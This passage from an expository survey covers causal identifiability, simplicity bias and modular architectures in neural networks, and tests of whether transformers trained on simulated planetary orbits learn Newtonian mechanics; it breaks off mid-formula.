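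Neural networks are also subject to this limit, even though a large enough network can approximate any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves this, using the networks' flexibility in the proof. The paper considers structural causal models in which a feedforward network computes each variable from its direct causes and uniform random noise.

They first show that, for any structural causal model whose variables have finitely many values, a model made of such networks matches it on all three layers. With finitely many values, there are only finitely many functions from a variable's causes to the variable. In the coin example there are four: copy, invert, always 0 and always 1. The noise only has to select one. A network can convert uniform noise into any set of selection probabilities, and it can compute any function on finitely many inputs.

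If the data from the true model do not determine the effects of interventions, then some rival model generates the same data but responds differently to an intervention. By the first result, some set of networks reproduces this rival exactly, so a developer who fits the data perfectly could end up with it. Extra capacity can't remove this possibility, because the proof relies on the networks being flexible enough to represent every rival.

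The theorem assumes variables with finitely many values, so it covers the coins but not the Gaussian models, which only illustrate the same point. It also does not rule out conclusions that rest on added assumptions. For example, anyone who knows that $X$ causes $Y$ and that the two share no hidden cause can read the effect of setting $X$ directly from the data. Xia and colleagues prove that if the causal graph is known and no two variables share an unobserved influence, the data determine the result of every intervention. They propose networks structured according to such a graph.

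### Recovering hidden factors from images

The coins and the Gaussian models come with named variables, but a network that receives pixels also has to work out what the variables are. Researchers have hoped that it could learn a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate corresponds to one underlying factor of the scene, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled images alone cannot guarantee such a representation.

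Suppose that every image depends on an object's size $z_1$ and its brightness $z_2$, which are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Now rotate these factors by 45 degrees:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The rotated factors $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. Since size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ can be computed from them, any process that generates images from size and brightness can be rewritten as one that generates the same images, with the same frequencies, from $u_1$ and $u_2$. But dimming the lights changes only $z_2$, while a network that has learned the rotated factors represents it as a change in both $u_1$ and $u_2$.

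The theorem shows that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix every factor into every new coordinate and leave the distribution unchanged. The factors need not be Gaussian, because a map can stretch each one until it is Gaussian, rotate the result, and then undo the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues also tested six existing methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Each variant adds a term to the loss meant to encourage disentanglement, for example by penalising statistical dependence between the numbers. The researchers trained every method with the same architecture on seven datasets of mostly artificial images, using six strengths of the added term and 50 random seeds per strength. They scored the resulting networks,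 more than 12,000 in all, with six measures of disentanglement.

On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed, which determines, for example, the network's initial weights. Because of the seed, a network with a bad setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

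Variation between runs would matter less if developers could recognise the successful ones, but measures of disentanglement require the true factors, which are unknown in real applications. Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, were not a reliable substitute. Settings chosen on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen network in 59.3 per cent of trials on another dataset, and in only 54.9 per cent when the measure also changed. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covers more than 14,000 networks and eight datasets and reaches the same conclusion.

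The experiment's results agree with the theorem but don't follow from it, since a particular family of methods might have had a bias that happened to suit these datasets. The experiment also didn't show that higher disentanglement scores let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues advise caution about this second result because none of the methods reliably produced disentangled representations.

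### Whether real data have helpful structure

Both theorems allow the data to come from almost any process. One objection is that real processes are not arbitrary, so a learner might use their regularities to avoid the rival solutions. Locatello and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that it requires two assumptions. The learner must favour a particular solution among those that fit the data, and the true process must match that solution.

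The shape of the noise is one example of structure that helps. Suppose that, in the forward model, $X$ and $N_Y$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so $Y$ is $-2$, 0 or 2. The variances and covariance are the same as before, so a linear reverse model would still need a slope of 1/2, and its noise would have to be $X-Y/2$. This noise is always 0 when $Y$ is 2 or $-2$, but it is $+1$ or $-1$ when $Y$ is 0. It therefore depends on $Y$, and no linear reverse model with independent noise can produce these data. Someone who is sure that the mechanism is linear and the noise independent can conclude that $X$ causes $Y$.

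Without that assurance, the data no longer determine the direction. The same data would arise if $Y$ were the cause and the mechanism set $X$ to $Y/2$ when $Y$ is not 0 and by a coin toss when $Y$ is 0. If that were the true mechanism, the linear analysis would give the wrong direction with high confidence. The data can't confirm the assumption, though they can sometimes refute it, because in some datasets neither direction leaves independent noise.

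The same pattern appears with hidden factors. Locatello and colleagues recall that independent non-Gaussian signals can be recovered from a linear mixture, but that no comparable result holds in general for nonlinear mixtures, such as the way the factors of a scene combine in an image.

The example also makes the phrase "measure zero" less alarming, because how common the ambiguity is depends on which models one considers possible. The causal direction can be inferred from the data in most linear models with independent noise, with the Gaussian case as the exception, but in almost none of the full set of structural causal models. The objection therefore succeeds only where there are independent reasons to consider a narrow class.

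### What networks prefer by default

Training a network still produces some solution, and the impossibility results would matter less if the network's inductive biases favoured causal features. Experimenters can test whether they do by using datasets in which several features predict the label, so that different predictors fit equally well.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. In one of the paper's datasets, each example has 50 features. For one feature, a boundary with a single piece separates the classes. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. Any one of the 50 features is enough to classify every example correctly.

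After training, they shuffled the values of chosen features among the examples, which removed any relation between those features and the label. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced performance to chance, a score of 0.5, while shuffling the other 49 left it at a perfect 1.0. The networks therefore depended entirely on the simplest feature, although networks of this kind learn five-band features quickly when nothing simpler is available. This happened even when noise limited the simple feature to 95 per cent accuracy and the banded features still allowed 100 per cent. In that case, the preference for the simple feature reduced accuracy on the training distribution itself.

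In one experiment, neural networks were trained on images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. The networks' predictions depended on the digit and did not change when the vehicle was changed. Neither adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors) nor averaging several networks removed this dependence. Such a dataset does not determine which feature is the true cause and which is spurious. A network that favours the simpler feature will therefore be right in some applications and wrong in others. It could go wrong when identifying cows photographed on grass, for example, because grass is probably easier to detect than the shape of a cow.

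Later work supports and qualifies the finding. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously define the bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines the digits and vehicles and reports that networks do attend to the vehicle when the analysis keeps only the top-ranked components of what they learned. A network may therefore contain information about the vehicle that its output doesn't use, which Shah and colleagues' shuffling test could not have detected.

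Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have a bias towards simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites recent experiments on parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. In those experiments, the bias was so strong that transformers failed to learn from some noisy datasets the researchers constructed.

Simplicity bias is also one of the leading explanations for why networks generalise. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews evidence that randomly initialised networks already tend towards simple functions, and that strengthening this tendency can improve results on images. Removing the bias would therefore be a poor remedy. The paper also notes that researchers measure simplicity in different ways, for example by the linearity of the decision boundary or by how sharply the output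 varies between inputs, so results from different studies may concern different properties.

### Rules and resemblance

A preference for simple features doesn't fully describe how a network combines the features it has learned. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, borrowed a test from cognitive psychology. A learner sees green diamonds labelled "dax" and purple diamonds labelled "fep", and must then label a green circle. Colour is the only feature that has varied, so "dax" is the natural answer. If the training set also includes purple circles labelled "fep", a learner that looks for the smallest sufficient rule still answers "dax", because colour explains every example. A learner that goes by overall resemblance has reason to choose either label, because the green circle shares its colour with the "dax" examples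 and its shape with some of the "fep" examples.

The difference in accuracy between these two conditions measures how far a learner relies on resemblance. In film reviews, the label was the sentiment and the irrelevant feature was the word "film". A small recurrent network trained on reviews without the word classified 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly. When the training set also included the word, but only in reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1 per cent, even though the added reviews were consistent with the rule the network had learned without them.

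Dasgupta and colleagues trained an image network to recognise men in photographs of faces and tested it on blond men, who were absent from the training set. Accuracy was 60 per cent when the training set included blond women and 75 per cent when it didn't. Another training set with the same correlation between hair colour and sex, but with a few blond men in it, caused almost no loss of accuracy, so the strength of the correlation does not explain the larger loss.

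These networks were small by current standards, and the size of the effect in modern pretrained networks is an open question. Still, the results suggest that networks do not always use too few features. A network may rely on one feature alone when that feature is much simpler than the others, but it tends to use more features than the task requires when it can readily learn several. Neither tendency selects for the features a causal predictor needs.

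### How the preference changes with more data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a theory of when a network switches from one kind of feature to another. They treat learning as compression. The cost of a predictor $p$ is the number of bits needed to describe it, $L(p)$, plus the extra bits needed to encode the labels of $N$ examples because its predictions are imperfect:

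$$\text{cost}(p)=L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

$D(p)$ is the average excess per example. With few examples, the cost of describing the predictor dominates, so a crude shortcut wins. With many, accuracy dominates. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are three candidates for classifying birds as water birds or land birds:

| Predictor | Bits to describe it | Excess bits per example | Cheapest when $N$ is |
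|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100 | 0.5 | below 2,250 |
| Shape of the bird | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,250 to 90,000 |
| Shape, plus clues to where the photograph was taken | 10,000 | 0 | above 90,000 |

The predictor that uses only shape is the one that should carry over to a new environment, but it is optimal only in the middle range. Beyond that range, the learner does better by inferring the environment from incidental details and adjusting its predictions to match, which can fail in an environment absent from the training data. More varied training environments make the background less useful, so the switch to shape happens earlier. If the clues to location are easy enough to learn, the middle range disappears.

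Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. The network had to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour, whose correlation with the label varied by environment, and a small watermark from a set of patterns specific to that environment. By varying the noise and the number of patterns, they could change how predictive each feature was and how hard it was to learn. They report that networks switched between features in the same order as the ideal compressor.

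This is one semi-synthetic benchmark, and real features don't have known description lengths. But if the theory holds more widely, collecting more pooled data from the same environments makes a network more robust if it still depends on the background and less robust if it has already learned to use shape.

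## Building causal structure into the architecture

Designers can restrict the solutions a network can learn, to discourage it from settling on whichever feature is simplest. Goyal and Bengio propose doing this with inductive biases drawn partly from causal models and partly from the psychology of conscious thought. They think deep learning owes part of its success to existing biases such as convolution, and that more data and computing power will not be enough without new ones. They draw on psychology because people deal with unfamiliar situations mainly by thinking about them deliberately. For example, a driver who can chat on the usual route home has to concentrate when roadworks block it.

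### Assumptions about how the world is organised

Goyal and Bengio's list concerns high-level variables, roughly the things people have words for, such as objects, properties and actions. They assume that dependencies among these variables are sparse, meaning each relation involves only a few of them. They point out that the relations in databases of facts often have only two arguments, as in "Paris is the capital of France". They also assume that knowledge is reusable. The rule for how a ball bounces applies to any ball, so a network should store it once and apply it to each ball in turn, as a computer program calls the same function with different arguments.

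A further assumption, that changes are localised, is close to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Locking a door in a maze changes one variable, although the best route may then be completely different. Goyal and Bengio support the assumption by arguing that people can often explain what has changed in a single sentence. They also observe that people invent new words when existing ones can't explain a change briefly. This weakens their argument, because anyone free to add variables can describe almost any change as local, so the assumption has definite content only once the variables are fixed.

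If the assumptions hold, a network built on them should handle new combinations of familiar elements, including combinations that have zero probability in the training distribution. It should also recover quickly from a shift, because it needs to relearn only the modules whose mechanisms changed. Goyal and Bengio expect the advantage to be greatest when data from the new distribution are scarce. With very large datasets, even a good prior may help less, and the flaws of an imperfect one are most apparent.

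### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the first networks of this kind. It is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, updating a memory called its state. In a standard recurrent network such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), every part of the state can influence every other part at every step. This suits processes that interact constantly, but two balls on a table move separately until they collide. To represent $k$ fully separate processes, a standard network would have to learn to set a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of its recurrent connections to exactly zero, or five sixths of them for six processes.

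Goyal and colleagues instead divide the state into modules, each with its own weights. Each time step has four stages.

1. Every module compares its state $h_k$ with the elements of the current input, such as the regions of a video frame. The comparison yields a set of positive weights that add up to 1, and the module receives the correspondingly weighted mixture of the elements:

$$A_k=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_k W^q_k\,(XW^e)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)XW^v$$

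Here $X$ holds the input elements, the matrices $W$ are learned weights, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors being compared. This operation is called attention. $X$ has an extra row of zeros, so a module can put most of its attention weight on an empty element.

2. The modules that give the least weight to the empty element become active. The designer sets their number in advance. If three modules give it weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and two may be active, the second and third are chosen.

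3. Each active module updates its state from its own share of the input, without using the states of the others. The inactive modules keep their states unchanged.

4. The active modules then read from the states of all the modules, through a second attention step, and add the result to their own. An inactive module can in this way supply something it stored much earlier.

These stages do not assign particular processes to particular modules. Goyal and colleagues rely on an earlier argument that competition for input tends to make modules independent if independent mechanisms generated the data.

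Most tests of the design changed part of a task between training and testing. In a copying task, the network reads a short sequence of characters, then a run of blanks, and must then reproduce the sequence. Training used 50 blanks and testing used 200. Error was measured by cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct character. The modular network had zero error at both lengths, with several numbers of modules. The error of an LSTM with 600 units rose from 0 to 3.56, and a transformer's rose to 0.54. The error rose only to 0.13 for a relational memory core, another network with several memory slots.

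In a second task, networks read images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. They trained on images of 14 by 14 pixels, or 196 steps, and then had to classify larger ones. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
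| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Relational memory core | 89.6 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The modular network's gain at 19 by 19 is large with four active modules. It does worse than the LSTM with five, and slightly better with all six. Three runs are too few to say how much of this is chance, but the benefit clearly depends on how many modules are active, which the principle of modularity doesn't determine.

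Both tasks also contain long stretches with no useful information, such as the blanks or the empty margins of an image. A network that leaves part of its state untouched during these stretches will remember better, whether or not its modules correspond to anything in the world. The bouncing-ball experiments come closer to the original idea. After training on videos of four balls, the modular network predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did. It also did better when trained on six to eight balls and tested on four. Doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units made little difference to the gap.

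Goyal and colleagues also replaced the LSTM in Atari-playing agents with their network, and scores improved across the whole suite. When they removed the competition for input, scores fell substantially but stayed above the LSTM's, so competition can't account for all of the improvement.

### Networks wired according to a causal graph

Xia and colleagues require the designer to supply the causal graph rather than leaving the structure to be learned in training, because flexible networks can fit the data perfectly and still mispredict the effects of interventions. In the resulting neural causal model, each variable has its own network, and the graph determines which other variables that network takes as inputs. If two variables share a hidden cause, their networks also share a noise input.

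For the virus example, with the measurements rounded to finitely many values, the model consists of three networks:

$$x_1=f_1(u_1),\qquad y=f_Y(x_1,u_Y),\qquad x_2=f_2(y,u_2)$$

After fitting the three networks to ordinary data, the designer can predict what happens when the instrument sticks at 10. To do this, the designer replaces $f_2$ with the constant 10 and runs the other two networks as before. The predicted severity of the illness doesn't change. In a model built on the reversed graph, severity depends on the instrument's reading, so the same replacement would change the predicted severity, even though that model can fit the training data equally well.

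Xia and colleagues prove that this kind of replacement gives the correct effect if the graph is right, the model reproduces the training distribution, and the graph and distribution together determine the effect. The individual networks don't have to compute the true equations, so the model's counterfactual predictions may still be wrong.

The last condition can fail when there are hidden causes. To check it, Xia and colleagues train two copies of the model to fit the data, while also pushing the effect in question as high as possible in one copy and as low as possible in the other. If both arrive at the same value, the effect is determined.

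In the two-coin example, $X$ is fair and $Y$ matches it 80 per cent of the time. Suppose someone sets $X$ to 1. If the graph has an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ and no hidden cause, both copies must give $Y = 1$ a probability of 0.8. If the graph also allows a hidden common cause, the data determine the response only in the half of cases where $X$ would have been 1 anyway, which contribute 0.4 to the probability. In the other half, $Y$ could respond in any way, so one copy can give a probability as low as 0.4 and the other as high as 0.9.

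In practice, imperfect training leaves a small gap between the copies even when the effect is determined, so Xia and colleagues have to choose a threshold below which they ignore the gap. A more basic limitation is that someone must already know the variables and the arrows between them. That may be realistic for hospital records, but nobody can draw a useful causal graph over the pixels of a photograph.

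### Whether the correct factorisation adapts faster

Even a model with the correct causal graph may not adapt quickly after a distribution shift. Bengio and others conjectured that, among candidate models, the one with the correct causal structure needs the fewest new examples to adapt, and they proposed using adaptation speed to discover causal directions. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) tested the conjecture in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* for a cause $X$ and an effect $Y$, each with $K$ possible values.

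The causal model stores $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$, and the anticausal model stores $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$. Both start with a perfect fit. An intervention then changes one mechanism, and each model adjusts its parameters $\theta$ by gradient descent, one new example at a time. After $T$ examples, the expected remaining error is at most

$$\frac{\lVert\theta^{(0)}-\theta^*\rVert^2/c\;+\;cB^2}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

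where $\theta^{(0)}$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ is the nearest optimum, $c$ sets the size of the steps and $B$ limits the size of the gradients. $B$ is the same for both models, so what separates them is the squared distance between the starting point and the optimum. The number of parameters to update doesn't appear in the formula, which means that counting the modules a change affects is not by itself an argument about speed.

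Le Priol and colleagues prove that when the intervention changes the distribution of the cause, the anticausal model's squared distance is at least $K$ times the causal model's. When the intervention instead sets the effect at random, independently of the cause, either model can be closer. The coins show both cases. The distances below use log-odds as parameters, centred so that each distribution's parameters sum to zero.

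| Change to the coins | Causal model | Anticausal model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that $X$ is 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| $Y$ ignores $X$ and is 1 with probability 0.9 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

In the second row, only the mechanism of $Y$ has changed. But the causal model stores that mechanism as a separate distribution for every value of $X$, and all of these have to change to the same new distribution. The anticausal model stores the distribution of $Y$ only once. It also has to unlearn the dependence of $X$ on $Y$, but the adjustment this takes doesn't grow as the new distribution of $Y$ becomes more extreme. A drastic intervention on the effect therefore favours the anticausal model, even though it is the wrong one.

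Simulations with 20 values per variable largely agreed with the theory. When Le Priol and colleagues drew the original mechanisms uniformly at random, the causal model adapted much faster after changes to the cause, and the anticausal model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it adapted faster on average over an equal mix of the two kinds of change. However, mechanisms drawn this way leave traces of the causal direction in the ordinary data. When the mechanisms were drawn to remove these traces, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause and none after changes to the effect. Gaussian variables gave a similar result. The heuristic thus seems to work best when ordinary data already reveal the causal direction, although an average advantage could still be useful to a learner that sees many different shifts.

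### New values of familiar factors

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, examined a wider range of priors on images. They used four datasets in which a few known factors, such as size, colour and position, determine each image, and trained networks to infer every factor from the image. A network that had learned how each factor shapes the image should be able to infer the factors whatever their values.

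The training sets left out parts of the range in a systematic way. In the composition split, every value appeared in training but certain combinations did not. The interpolation split omitted values in between those shown, and the extrapolation split omitted all values above a threshold, so that a network might see small and medium objects in training and large ones in the test. Schott and colleagues scored each factor by

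$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the factor}}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 networks using 17 approaches, including plain and convolutional networks, networks with built-in rotational symmetry, deep image classifiers with and without pretraining on ImageNet photographs, and disentanglement methods, some of which learned from pairs of related images. No approach succeeded on all the splits. The losses were largest on photographs of real objects attached to a robotic finger, but most networks handled new combinations and intermediate values well on a dataset of simple rendered rooms. The researchers suggest that this was because the walls, floor and object were nearly always in the same place, so a network could read each colour from a fixed spot.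 In the robotic finger photographs, a network had to locate the finger before it could identify the colour of its tip.

When extrapolating, the networks nearly always gave answers too close to the training average. If the objects in training had an average size of 2, a network might judge an object of size 6 to be size 3. Different architectures tended to make similar errors, which suggests that the choice among these priors mattered little for this kind of shift.

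The disentanglement methods did worse than direct training on the labels, even though networks with better disentangled representations tended to predict better (correlation 0.63). When Schott and colleagues supplied a representation that matched the true factors except for their order and sign, the prediction step generalised almost perfectly, with $R^2$ of at least 0.99. Separating the factors would therefore help greatly if it worked everywhere, but none of the methods achieved this outside the range of the training data.

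One result also weakens part of the case for special architectures. When only one factor took a value not seen in training, the networks still inferred the other factors fairly accurately. Goyal and Bengio favour modular designs partly because a change in one place should leave the rest intact, but ordinary networks already behaved roughly that way here. They failed to follow a single factor beyond the range seen in training, and it is not obvious how dividing a network into modules would help with that. However, none of the 17 approaches used competing modules, so the study does not directly test designs such as Recurrent Independent Mechanisms.

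### Whether modules find the mechanisms

A direct test of modular designs requires data whose mechanisms are known. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated such data from sets of 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest version, each example has two random inputs and a label $c$ that says which rule applies, and the rule is a particular weighted sum of the inputs:

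$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

Other versions used rules suited to recurrent networks or to attention. Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of network, all of which received the label along with the inputs.

- The monolithic network is a single large network.
- The modular network has one module per rule. Each module produces an answer and a confidence score, and the output is the average of the answers weighted by confidence.
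- A variant computes the weights from the label alone, so the other inputs cannot distract it.
- In the ground-truth modular network, the label switches on exactly one module, a different one for each rule.

They trained about 20,000 networks and tested them on data from the training distribution, on inputs with a larger variance and, where possible, on sequences of a different length. The ground-truth network did best in most of the comparisons. It had an advantage both in and out of distribution, and this advantage grew with the number of rules. The ordinary modular network usually beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well or sometimes better.

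To find out why, Mittal and colleagues measured collapse and specialisation among the modules. Collapse means that some modules are hardly used. With $R$ equally common rules and $R$ modules, it can be measured by $1-R\,\min_m p(m)$, where $p(m)$ is module $m$'s share of the total activity. Poor specialisation means that knowing which module is active reveals little about which rule applies. It can be measured by $1-I/\log R$, where $I$ is the mutual information between module and rule and $\log R$ is its maximum. Lower values are better for both, but a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as an example with four rules shows.

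| How four modules share four rules | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One rule each | 0 | 0 |
| One module handles two rules and another is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

The trained modular networks specialised better than random assignment would, but they remained far from one rule per module, and they suffered from collapse, which random assignment does not. Both problems grew worse with more rules, which is where specialisation would have helped most. Computing the weights from the label alone helped only slightly. Mittal and colleagues suggest remedies such as load balancing, which some large language models use to spread work evenly among their modules. But the last row of the table shows that modules can share work evenly without specialising at all.

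The experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, and the researchers did not tune each network's settings. They also drew new data at every training step, so the results don't show whether modules help more when examples are scarce, as Goyal and Bengio would predict. But other conditions were favourable, since the modular network had exactly the right number of modules, the data came from separate rules, and the input included a label identifying the rule. Training still did not find the perfect division of labour between modules, although the network could represent it.

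Better training would not be enough with images, because unlabelled images cannot determine whether two modules should represent an object's size and brightness or rotated mixtures of the two. Goyal and Bengio accept that modularity alone is not sufficient, because there could be a huge number of ways to divide knowledge into modules. They propose preferring the division in which each change in the world affects only a few modules. A learner can apply that criterion only if its data show what happened before and after a change, which pooled samples do not.

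## A test case in which transformers are trained on planetary orbits

Planetary motion is a good test of whether a network has learned a mechanism, because physicists know the mechanism exactly and two different methods predict the same orbits. One method fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions, and the other computes the force on the planet. Several groups have trained transformers on simulated orbits and checked which method the networks resemble.

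### Continuing an ellipse and computing a force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus:

$$r=\frac{a(1-e^2)}{1+e\cos(\theta-\theta_0)}$$

$r$ is the planet's distance from the sun and $\theta$ its direction. The constant $a$ is half the ellipse's longest diameter, $e$ is the eccentricity (0 for a circle, and closer to 1 the more elongated the ellipse), and $\theta_0$ is the direction of the point closest to the sun. Anyone with enough past positions can solve for these constants and continue the curve. The planet's speed along the curve then follows from Kepler's rule that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

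Isaac Newton's law instead gives the planet's acceleration at each moment, where $\vec r$ is its position relative to the sun, $M$ the sun's mass and $G$ a constant. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, it leads to a simple rule for the next position:

$$\frac{d^2\vec r}{dt^2}=-GM\frac{\vec r}{\lVert\vec r\rVert^3},\qquad \vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\Delta t^2\,GM\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3}$$

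The terms $2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}$ repeat the last step in a straight line, and the final term adds the sun's pull. Suppose $GM=1$, the time step is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull changes the predicted position to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. The rule uses only the last two positions, whereas the ellipse method benefits from a long record.

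For one planet and a fixed sun, Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipse, so no collection of such orbits can distinguish the two methods. An intervention can. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape. Someone using Newton's law would only have to halve $M$ to predict this, but an ellipse fitted to the earlier positions would still predict a circular orbit.

### Accurate orbits and false force laws

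Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had up to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The network received only positions, one week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the rest. The simulation ignored gravity between planets and placed each planet by solving Kepler's equation, which gives the position on a known ellipse at a given time.

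The network predicted the next position with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

To test whether the network had learned more than the shape of orbits, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. They reasoned that a learner's inductive bias shows in how it extrapolates from a few examples. A tester proposes a state, meaning the facts about an input that should matter, such as the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The tester then creates many small datasets whose labels depend only on that state, continues training (fine-tunes) a separate copy of the network on each, and examines the predictions for other inputs.

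With finitely many states and labels of 0 or 1, two measures summarise the result. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state of input $x$ and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The measures are probabilities over random datasets and pairs of inputs:

$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

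R-IB is high if the network makes the same predictions for inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB is high if its predictions differ between states. In one test, each input was a list of moves along a row of five squares. Starting from the first square, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second, so the two lists should always get the same prediction. A network that predicted 0 for every input would score perfectly on R-IB but fail on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

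A transformer trained to predict the next move along the row always chose a legal one, but it scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM. In the board game Othello, 99.9 per cent of the transformer's top predictions were legal moves, but its D-IB was 0.62, below the 0.84 of a transformer with no earlier training. Its D-IB was lower still, at 0.46, for pairs of different boards that allow the same next moves, so it confused such boards more often than others. Predicting legal moves doesn't require telling these boards apart, just as predicting orbits doesn't require calculating a force. Despite the low scores, the earlier training raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more tiles from 75 to 96 per cent.

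For orbits, where the state is continuous, Vafa and colleagues built 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose labels were linear functions of the state. They compared the fine-tuned networks with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The networks often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. On the eight planets of our solar system, with 1 per cent of the true forces as labels, most of the predicted arrows had the wrong size or direction. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that matches a set of predictions. The true law is $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star. Five samples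 of systems gave five different formulas, including

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\!\Big(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\Big).$$

The particular formulas mean little, since the search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple law. Their disagreement is more informative, because the same search found the true law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

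The oracle had an advantage over the network because it received the masses. A light planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the network cannot infer it from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move. Its predictions gave $F\propto m_1/e^r$, so the missing masses are probably not the whole explanation.

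Three large language models from 2025 did little better. Each received 450 positions and ten force values per system, without being told that the values were forces, and they mostly predicted the values at the other positions poorly. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the study tested whether models have so far gone from making good predictions to learning the underlying laws, not whether they can.

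### Positions as unrelated tokens

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure and changed three things. They began with the coordinates, which Vafa and colleagues had divided into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (one AU is the distance from the earth to the sun). Each bin was a separate token with its own embedding, a list of 768 numbers that starts out random. The embeddings of neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike at first than those of distant bins, and the network had to learn the order of the bins from the data.

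Liu and colleagues searched the original trained network's embeddings for the direction that best matched true position. The fit had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. The embeddings preserved the rough layout of space but not its detail, so a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

To see what controls the quality of this map, they trained small transformers on sine waves with $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens. The results followed a scaling law:

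$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

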